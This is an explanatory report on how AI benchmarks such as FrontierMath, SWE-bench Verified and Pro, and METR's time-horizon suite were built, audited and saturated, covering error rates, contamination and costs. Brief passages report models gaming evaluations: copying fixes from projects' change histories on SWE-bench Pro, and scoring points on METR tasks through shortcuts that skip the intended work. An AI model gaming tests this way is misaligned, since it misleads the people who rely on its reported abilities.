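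Epoch AI accepted most of the criticism. It conceded that it had not systematically told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, although the contract had allowed it to. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. The invitation to the Berkeley meeting did state that OpenAI was paying and would have access to most of the problems.

The withheld problems later made it possible to test directly whether OpenAI had an unfair advantage. In the original set, OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. In Tier 4, it had 28 problems with their solutions and could not see the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares an OpenAI model's results on the withheld problems with its results on the rest.

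| GPT-5.4 Pro, original set | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and the larger one is in the opposite direction from the one suspected. But with only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the test can't rule out a substantial advantage.

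Privacy also made it hard for outsiders to interpret the scores. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini but Epoch AI measured 11%, and nobody else could run the problems to see why. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI had used better software around the model, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Glazer wrote that he wasn't sure keeping the problems private was worth the trouble. For future projects, he suggested collecting perhaps 30 new problems a month, testing every model on them at once and then publishing them.

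### From 1 error in 20 to 42%

Before the release, Epoch AI had a second group of reviewers examine a random sample of the problems. They found errors that needed correcting in about 1 in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and said they would expand expert review to reduce FrontierMath's error rate.

The true error rate was far higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, and had people check them before it changed any scores. On 12 June it released a second version of the evaluation, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

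| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 | 338 |

An unlucky sample can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. If 42% of problems have errors, the chance of finding at most one such problem in a random sample of 20 is about 1 in 3,500.

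It also seems unlikely that the early problems were much better than the later ones. If only 5% of the first 119 had errors, or six problems, then 122 of the remaining 181 in the main set would have to have errors, a rate of 67%. Quality may have slipped as the set grew, but Tier 4, which came last, had an error rate of only 38%.

The most likely explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. If the sample had a 42% error rate and they found 5%, they caught about one error in eight. This fits Epoch AI's description of the errors as "small but critical", since a missing condition or a slip in the last step of a calculation is easy to overlook in a long solution, especially for reviewers who follow the writer's argument instead of solving the problem themselves. Small mistakes are also more damaging in this answer format than in a proof, where a marker can forgive an arithmetic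 slip. A verifier that compares final answers will reject every correct solution if the stored answer is off by one.

Solving each problem independently would have caught many of these errors, but this would have taken hours or days per problem, about as much work as writing the set again. Models could not help in 2024 because they could solve almost none of the problems. By 2026 they could solve most of them, so a disagreement between a strong model and the answer key was a good reason to recheck the problem, as the physicists found with TheoPhysEval. The errors therefore became easy to find only when the evaluation was close to saturation.

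Publishing problems doesn't guarantee that someone will find the mistakes either. The first of FrontierMath's public samples, about prime numbers, contained a formula that made no sense. The sample had been online for four months before anyone reported the mistake, although *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says it takes five minutes to spot. The problem's writer agreed that the formula was wrong but thought readers could work out the intended meaning. On another public sample, the verifier had been marking several models wrong even though they gave the right answer to the problem as stated.

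Reviewers can also misjudge how hard a problem is. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's writer did not know the preprint existed.

Tier 4's error rate was no higher than the main set's, even though the $7,500 reward for defeating o4-mini could have favored faulty problems, as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam probably did. At this level o4-mini probably failed most sound problems too, so rewarding its failures did little to raise the share of faulty ones. However, Tier 4's errors were harder to repair, and Epoch AI removed 14% of the tier, compared with under 2% of the main set.

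### What the errors did to the scores

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected set, while the rankings stayed similar. One would expect this if the errors mostly caused the verifier to reject correct answers, because that would lower every model's score by roughly the same proportion.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4 after Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that takes its figures from secondary leaderboards. The errors could account for nearly all of that rise. The old score is 17 of 48 problems. If the model had failed all 19 faulty problems, removing seven of them and giving it credit for the 12 that Epoch AI corrected would raise its score to 29 of 41, or 71%. Scores also vary by chance between runs of the same model, so the close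 match may be partly luck.

This jump is also some evidence that GPT-5.5 had not memorised the answers. A model that had memorised the old answer key would have matched its wrong answers before the revision and lost credit for them afterwards. Epoch AI used models to find the errors, so the corrections may favour models' answers. The human check was the main protection against that.

Errors of this kind lower high scores by more percentage points than low ones. If models get no credit on faulty problems and 43% of the main set is faulty, the reported score is 57% of what it should be. A model that should score 3% gets just under 2%, which hardly matters, but one that should score 87% gets 50%. GPT-5.4 Pro's record on the original main set was 50%, so it may already have been solving most of the sound problems while half of the evaluation still seemed out of reach. Reported scores would have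 levelled off before progress did.

Test conditions also lowered some scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organization gave models ten times as much text to work with in November 2025 because more and more of them were running out before they finished. In January 2026 it fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems, including one whose verifier had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models. Each problem in the 48-problem set is worth about two percentage points.

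### Saturation

The corrected evaluation was nearly saturated on the day it appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which are public and don't count toward the score. Claude Fable 5 therefore failed only five of the other 41.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%) in September 2026, three months after the revision and 14 months after the tier's launch. OpenAI had access to part of the tier, but that can't explain the result. Epoch AI originally withheld 20 of the problems and removed only seven from the whole tier, so at least 13 of the withheld problems remain. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem overall, so it solved at least 12 of those.

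A year earlier, Naskręcki had expected models to need two or three years to saturate the tier. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had predicted that FrontierMath would probably saturate within two years, possibly sooner. Epoch AI has since turned to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved questions that it owns outright.

At the Berkeley meeting, the judges chose the best problem partly by guessing which would take AI longest to solve. According to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra solved the tier's last unsolved problem. Another model had already solved the one problem Astra missed.

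## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: validating tasks taken from public code

Unlike FrontierMath, SWE-bench cost almost nothing to write. Programmers had already produced the problems and solutions for its programming tasks while maintaining public software. The expense came later, from checking which tasks were fair. OpenAI had developers screen the tasks in 2024 but found in 2026 that many bad ones had got through. It then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later.

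### How a bug fix becomes a task

Much of the world's open-source software is on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user who finds a bug describes it in a post called an issue. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request. It often includes unit tests, which are short programs that check whether one part of the software works correctly. Once the project accepts the change, the issue can serve as a problem, the new code as its solution and the tests as a verifier.

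*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. It then ran the tests with and without each change, and dropped the pull request if the software wouldn't install or no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, or about 2.5% of the pull requests. Software did nearly all the filtering, so rejecting most of the pull requests cost very little.

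The model gets the issue text and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must make the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. The code averages 438,000 lines, and the original fix edited an average of 33. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

The weakness of this method is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that the software ignores an option called "copy" and asks whether he is missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the option, so a model that made it work would fail the test. To pass, the model's code must warn that the option is being retired, in wording the maintainers chose in a discussion the model can't read.

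### 5,097 reviews for 500 tasks

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge whether its models could work autonomously, which it tracks as a risk, and it suspected that the scores understated their ability. It worked with SWE-bench's builders and 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. They then rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. Three developers reviewed each task, and a single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove it.

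After 5,097 reviews, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly for unfair tests. Reviewers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of tasks and unclear descriptions in 38.3%. About 539 tasks remained, and OpenAI kept 500 of them, including as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour. The final set contains 29% of the tasks reviewed, and the project required about ten reviews for every task accepted.

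OpenAI didn't publish the hours or cost of labelling SWE-bench Verified. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) estimate that it took 2,265 engineer-hours, or 27 minutes per review. They had tried the procedure themselves on 840 similar tasks, with two reviewers for each. Each review took 20 to 40 minutes, for a total of 882 person-hours. They put the cost of manual labelling at about $100 per task. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses the same cost and an average of 1.05 person-hours per task, which implies about $95 an hour.

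At that rate, 2,265 hours would have cost about $216,000, or $430 per accepted task. If each review took 20 to 40 minutes, the total would be $160,000 to $320,000. These figures are this report's calculations from outsiders' estimates, and they exclude OpenAI's staff time. Divided among 93 people, the work comes to about three days each, so hiring a large team probably kept the calendar time short.

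GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified. If it solved 33.2% of the tasks that passed the screening, it must have solved about 8% of those that failed, to average 16% overall. The reviewers therefore removed some tasks that a model could solve, as OpenAI expected from such a strict rule, but GPT-4o couldn't solve most of the tasks they removed. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, so the gain didn't come only from a larger share of easy tasks.

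OpenAI's reviewers often disagreed. Oliva and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. The reviewers reached 0.41 on the tests and a little over 0.2 on the descriptions. The SPICE team's seven members were all software engineering researchers, and they met at least weekly during seven weeks of labelling to discuss disagreements. They agreed no better than OpenAI's reviewers, and all of them reported burnout.

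### What the reviewers missed

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, which meant at least 828 reviews for just over a quarter of the set. Another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

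The engineers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%). OpenAI chose those tasks because a strong model, o3, kept failing them, so the rate can't be applied to all 500. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, but the 362 unaudited tasks may have flaws too. Tests that reject correct fixes are probably rarer among them, since o3 usually passed. However, a test that accepts wrong fixes would make a task look easy and keep it out of the audit.

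In 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type annotations in the diagrams it draws. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a solution that gives its function any other name fails before the tests run.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them, so models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. *PAIChecker* (2026) traces this mismatch to the way the tasks are built, since a pull request linked to an issue may have been meant to do more than fix that issue. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

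So many flawed tasks got past three reviewers partly because flawed tasks were so common. The screening removed about 1,160 tasks. If all of those were flawed, and so were 16.4% (88) of the 539 remaining tasks, the reviewers caught 93% of the flawed tasks, a far higher rate than FrontierMath's reviewers achieved. The true rate was lower, because the screening also removed some sound tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%, but its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the evaluation "Flawed".

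### Fixes reproduced from memory

A second disadvantage of public code is that AI developers train models on it. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by comparing results on pull requests from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, which the researchers found promising. But every model in that comparison solved less than 5% of the tasks, so there were few successes to compare.

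In 2026 OpenAI tested directly whether models had memorised Verified tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to elicit memorised details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. For the strongest cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three tested models reproduced original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a fix down to the line numbers when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

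OpenAI published examples but no count, so its test doesn't show how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who knew later versions of Django might have remembered it too, so GPT-5.2 hadn't necessarily memorised the task itself. Either way, it passed by using information about a later change to Django.

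OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected models' exposure to the tasks in training. It stopped reporting the scores 18 months after releasing the set and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 to fix the known faults of its predecessor. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories. To discourage AI developers from training on the public code, Scale AI chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. It also bought private code from startups.

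| Part of SWE-bench Pro | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 copyleft projects | Open |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 copyleft projects | Private, to check later for overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startup codebases | Private, with published scores |

The tasks in SWE-bench Pro require larger changes than those in Verified, where 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues left out small edits, and the average solution in Pro changes 107 lines across four files.

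OpenAI had thrown out vague tasks, whereas Scale AI had people rewrite the descriptions and add a list of requirements, along with the names of any functions used in the tests. If a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements are supposed to include that message. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the added text and 8.4% without it. Engineers also built the software environment for each task by hand, and reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

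OpenAI reports that the top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes the final score to Claude Fable 5. GPT-5 set the first score at its medium reasoning setting, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. At its high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in a later run, for which Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists no cost limit and up to 250 turns. A model that already existed at the start could therefore have achieved about a third of the 57-point rise.

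Developers also run the evaluation with their own software and report higher scores than Scale AI does. The top score on the leaderboard, which doesn't include Claude Fable 5, is 61.5%. On the commercial tasks, under the original limits, GPT-5 at its high setting scored only 15.7%. The startups' code may be harder, or models may have done better on the public tasks because they had seen some of the public code.

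The licences didn't keep the public tasks entirely out of training data. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorisation in them than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Anthropic's own checks also flagged some problems as possibly memorised when it released Claude Opus 4.7, according to a footnote quoted in ddxgz's *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*. Some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which required no memorisation. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI guards against such copying on Verified by deleting the later history and blocking network access.

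On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each suspect task by running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the total. Five engineers also reviewed each suspect task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, this is a share of all the public tasks.

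Many of the faults were familiar. Some tests were too strict, and some instructions left out things that the tests required, despite the added text. Other instructions were misleading. *What is SWE-bench Pro*, a guide by the software vendor Verdent, describes a task that asks for one leading space where the hidden test requires two. Other tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

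OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and advised developers to examine results on it carefully. It now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. That would give up the main saving of the SWE-bench method, which is not having to pay someone to write each task.

### A ceiling below 100%

Flawed tests limit scores just as wrong answer keys do in Humanity's Last Exam. If no model can pass the 82 flawed tasks in Verified, the highest possible score is 83.6%. This limit may partly explain the slowdown that prompted OpenAI's first audit.

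| SWE-bench Verified | Six months earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 74.9% | 80.9% |
| Failure rate on all 500 tasks | 25.1% | 19.1% |
| Failure rate on the other 418, if models solved no flawed task | 10.4% | 3.2% |

The failure rate fell by about a quarter on the full set. Under the assumption in the last row, it would have fallen by more than two thirds on the tasks outside the flawed group, a difference that matters to anyone fitting a trend to the scores. But that assumption is too simple, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 nearly impossible tasks. If the February leader also solved 31 of the 82, it failed about 11% of the others. The overall score doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

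In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) measured the effect more directly. They gave two models from different companies each task's description and tests, and flagged a task if both models predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified as good or bad, this method caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks (23%). The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks were also harder, but the gap in solve rates stayed above 50 percentage points at every difficulty level.

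Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen only the unjustified requirements in the flagged tests, and reran 2,186 submitted solutions that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Weakening any test lets more solutions pass, so for comparison they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29% of the failed solutions passed, mostly on five tasks. If every newly passing solution to a flagged task were correct, each of the 30 systems would solve 33 to 60 more tasks, raising its score by 7 to 12 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because a loosened test can let a wrong solution through.

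Weak tests cause the opposite error by accepting incorrect solutions. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened Verified's tests and found that about 20% of previously accepted solutions then failed. Software problems can also lower scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run models on Verified, and their scores improved significantly. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477.

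It turned out to be possible to score above the false ceiling. Anthropic reported 95.0% on Verified for Claude Fable 5, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The table compares the model's scores with the ceilings implied by OpenAI's audits. Tasks whose main fault was a weak test don't lower the Pro ceiling, since a weak test doesn't make a correct fix fail.

| | Verified | Pro, public tasks |
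|---|---|---|
| Tasks likely to reject correct fixes | 82 of 500 | 170 to 180 of 731 |
| Implied ceiling | 83.6% | 75% to 77% |
| Claude Fable 5's score | 95.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewest flawed tasks it must have solved | 57 | 26 to 36 |

A model can pass such a task by guessing what the maintainers did. The guess is sometimes easy, and nearly all the top systems passed the four tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges had wrongly flagged. The model may also work out the missing detail from the surrounding code, or remember it from training. To tell these explanations apart, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the missing details from the issue, first with the code and then without it, and comparing models released at different times.

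## METR's long software tasks: paying people to measure difficulty

A score on FrontierMath or SWE-bench Pro shows how many problems a model solved, but not how long those problems would take a person. OpenAI's reviewers estimated how long each SWE-bench Verified fix would take a programmer, without making the fix themselves. METR pays skilled people to do its tasks and records how long they take. This puts very different tasks on a single scale, minutes or hours of human work, which METR also uses to state each model's ability. This method makes harder items more expensive, because a harder item is one that takes a paid person longer.

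### From human hours to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | What a task looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Say which of four files is a shell script |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Work out from examples how to convert one data format to another, and write the script (56 minutes) |
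| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Get the best result possible on an open-ended problem in machine-learning research |

Programs score every task. Unlike the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, Kwa and colleagues didn't choose tasks by whether models failed them. They wrote the SWAA tasks before seeing any model's attempts, and most HCAST tasks resemble useful work rather than being as hard as possible. Because the tasks vary widely in length, the researchers could plot models as weak as GPT-2 and as strong as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one chart.

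Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), and t is the time the task takes a person. h and β come from fitting the curve to one model's results. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

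The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. The curve then predicts that it would succeed on a third of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks.

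A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

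To measure progress, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the frontier horizon's doubling time, which was 212 days, or about seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025.

### Nearly nine hours of work per usable time

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners. They had about five years of experience on average. On HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. They worked in the same software environment as the models. METR recorded their screens and voices so that reviewers could check for cheating, and it threw out attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools.

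Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR's own staff did the 249 SWAA baselines, each of which lasted seconds. The other 558, on HCAST and RE-Bench, took almost all of the time, averaging 4.5 hours each. Only 286 of those 558 succeeded, so METR needed almost nine hours of skilled work for each successful baseline. Elsewhere, Kwa and colleagues report the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts on HCAST, so between 38% and 49% of attempts failed or had to be thrown out.

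People failed tasks by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a failed attempt costs money but doesn't contribute to the estimate.

RE-Bench avoids this waste by fixing the time and measuring the score. Its baseliners tried to get the best result they could, and METR averaged the scores of those who worked for seven to nine hours. A model must reach that average to pass. Even a baseliner who did badly therefore supplied useful data. But METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours, so these tasks can't show whether a model could handle a longer one.

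Baselines also help validate the tasks. At least one person completed each task, which showed that its instructions were sufficient. Some of those people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so their times didn't count as baselines. METR had no usable baseline for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it estimated how long they would take.

### How models outgrew the suite

METR released version 1.1 of its suite in January 2026, ten months after the original.

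| | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |

The 73 tasks METR added in this release were existing HCAST tasks that it had left out of the original suite and that had since passed its quality checks. It also removed 15 of the old tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily get the points without doing the intended work. The removed and changed tasks make up 32% of the original suite, although people had completed every task in it. A person who finishes a task honestly shows that it is possible, but may not notice a shortcut or a scoring error that affects only other solutions.

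METR had timed six long tasks for version 1, and Kwa and colleagues list baselines for six RE-Bench tasks. If these are the same tasks, METR had no measured human times above eight hours, because it had set the RE-Bench times in advance.

The larger suite was nearly saturated by the end of February, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated times above eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. On 8 May, 99 days after releasing version 1.1, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

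METR released version 2 on 20 November, 28 weeks after that notice. It came with a report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title also includes the phrase "getting harder to measure", referring to the same capabilities.

### What a 32-hour baseline costs

The obvious remedy is to time people on longer tasks. The METR researcher estimated that two baselines on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and cost more than $1 million, or at least $312 an hour. That is more than three times the $95 an hour that outsiders assumed for labelling SWE-bench Verified. METR's original 2,529 hours would have cost about $240,000 at the lower rate and $790,000 at the higher one.

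The figure of 3,200 hours applies only if every attempt succeeds. To get two successful baselines per task, METR would need 3,200 hours divided by the success rate, assuming failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Attempts needed | Hours | Cost at $312 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 3,200 | $1.0 million |
| 62% | 161 | 5,100 | $1.6 million |
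| 51% | 195 | 6,200 | $2.0 million |
| 25% | 400 | 12,800 | $4.0 million |

The middle rows use the two success rates calculated from Kwa and colleagues' counts. People who fail may stop early. If they stopped halfway on average, the total at a 51% success rate would be 4,700 hours instead of 6,200. But METR got those success rates on tasks that mostly took eight hours or less. A contractor has more chances to make an unrecoverable mistake in a 32-hour task, and more reasons to quit, so the last row may be more realistic.

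Baselines also become more expensive as models improve. A builder who wants tasks at the edge of what models can do needs baselines about as long as the current time horizon, so at a constant wage the price of each baseline doubles whenever the horizon does. Version 2 puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, which means the price grows about tenfold a year. The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already derived the same rate from the January data. Under METR's older estimate of seven months, the price would have grown only 3.3-fold a year.

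The next table starts from the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and assumes that tenfold growth continues.

| | Frontier horizon | Cost of one successful baseline | Working time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | $3,700 | A day and a half |
| February 2027 | 120 hours | $37,000 | Three weeks |
| February 2028 | 1,200 hours | $370,000 | Seven months |

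At these lengths, time becomes as much of a problem as money. A person works about 600 hours in 3.6 months. If the trend held, the frontier horizon would reach 600 hours around October 2027. After that, it would more than double in the time a baseliner needs to finish one frontier-length task.

### Estimates in place of timings

METR has mostly stopped timing people on its longest tasks. It used estimated times for 26 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1. Some estimates came from experts. Others came from quality-assurance runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it works, without the strict conditions of a baseline. METR also drew on the measured times of similar tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls the results "guesstimated".

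An expert can presumably estimate the length of a week-long task in far less than a week, so using estimates removes most of the cost. Estimates are less accurate than measured times, though, and how much this matters depends on whether the errors are the same for short and long tasks.

Suppose one model has a true horizon of 10 minutes and another, released two years later, has one of 160 minutes. That is four doublings in 24 months, or one every six months. If all the recorded human times are twice the true ones, the measured horizons are 20 and 320 minutes, and the doubling time is still six months. If only the short tasks are wrong, with recorded times half the true ones, the measured horizons are 5 and 160 minutes. That is five doublings, so the measured doubling time falls to 4.8 months.

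Kwa and colleagues found an error of this kind when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's time estimates for the easiest tasks were too low compared with the time METR's contractors needed. With those estimates, recent models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the low estimates probably explain at least part of the difference.

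In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty in human times affects METR's results. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, even if it comes from a few attempts or a guess. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty through to the final figures, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

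The horizons themselves were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress. A policy that depends on whether models can do a week of work would therefore rest on weaker evidence than a forecast of how fast the horizon is growing.

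METR leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates, which is one source of systematic error. Suppose two people finish a task in four and nine hours, and a third gives up after twelve. METR records the geometric mean of four and nine, which is six hours, although the third person's attempt suggests that the task often takes longer. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, would count that attempt as evidence that the task takes more than twelve hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, so counting those failures would make tasks look longer than they are.

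Other conventions have effects of similar size. If one person takes two hours on a task and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. METR estimates that choices like this could change horizons by more than a quarter. It argues that its choices are reasonable and thinks consistency matters most, since a convention that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the trend.

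The choice of people can matter far more than any of this. On a small set of real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor 32 hours might take someone who knows the code between two and six hours. METR therefore advises readers to think of its times as those of a new hire or a freelancer with little background knowledge. Again, this gap does not change the trend if it is the same for short and long tasks.

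METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that would affect the trend and that ErnestScribbler could not rule out. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy ones, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. Outsiders could check this only if METR released more data about its baseliners.

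Human time would be an uneven scale of difficulty for models even if every timing were perfect. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. He fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted results better than METR's did.

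If the scale has another flat stretch at around 100 hours, models will cross it quickly, and the chart will seem to show a sudden acceleration. Analysts would need many long tasks with reliable human times to recognise the flat stretch. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the time horizons, particularly as these evaluations include longer tasks.

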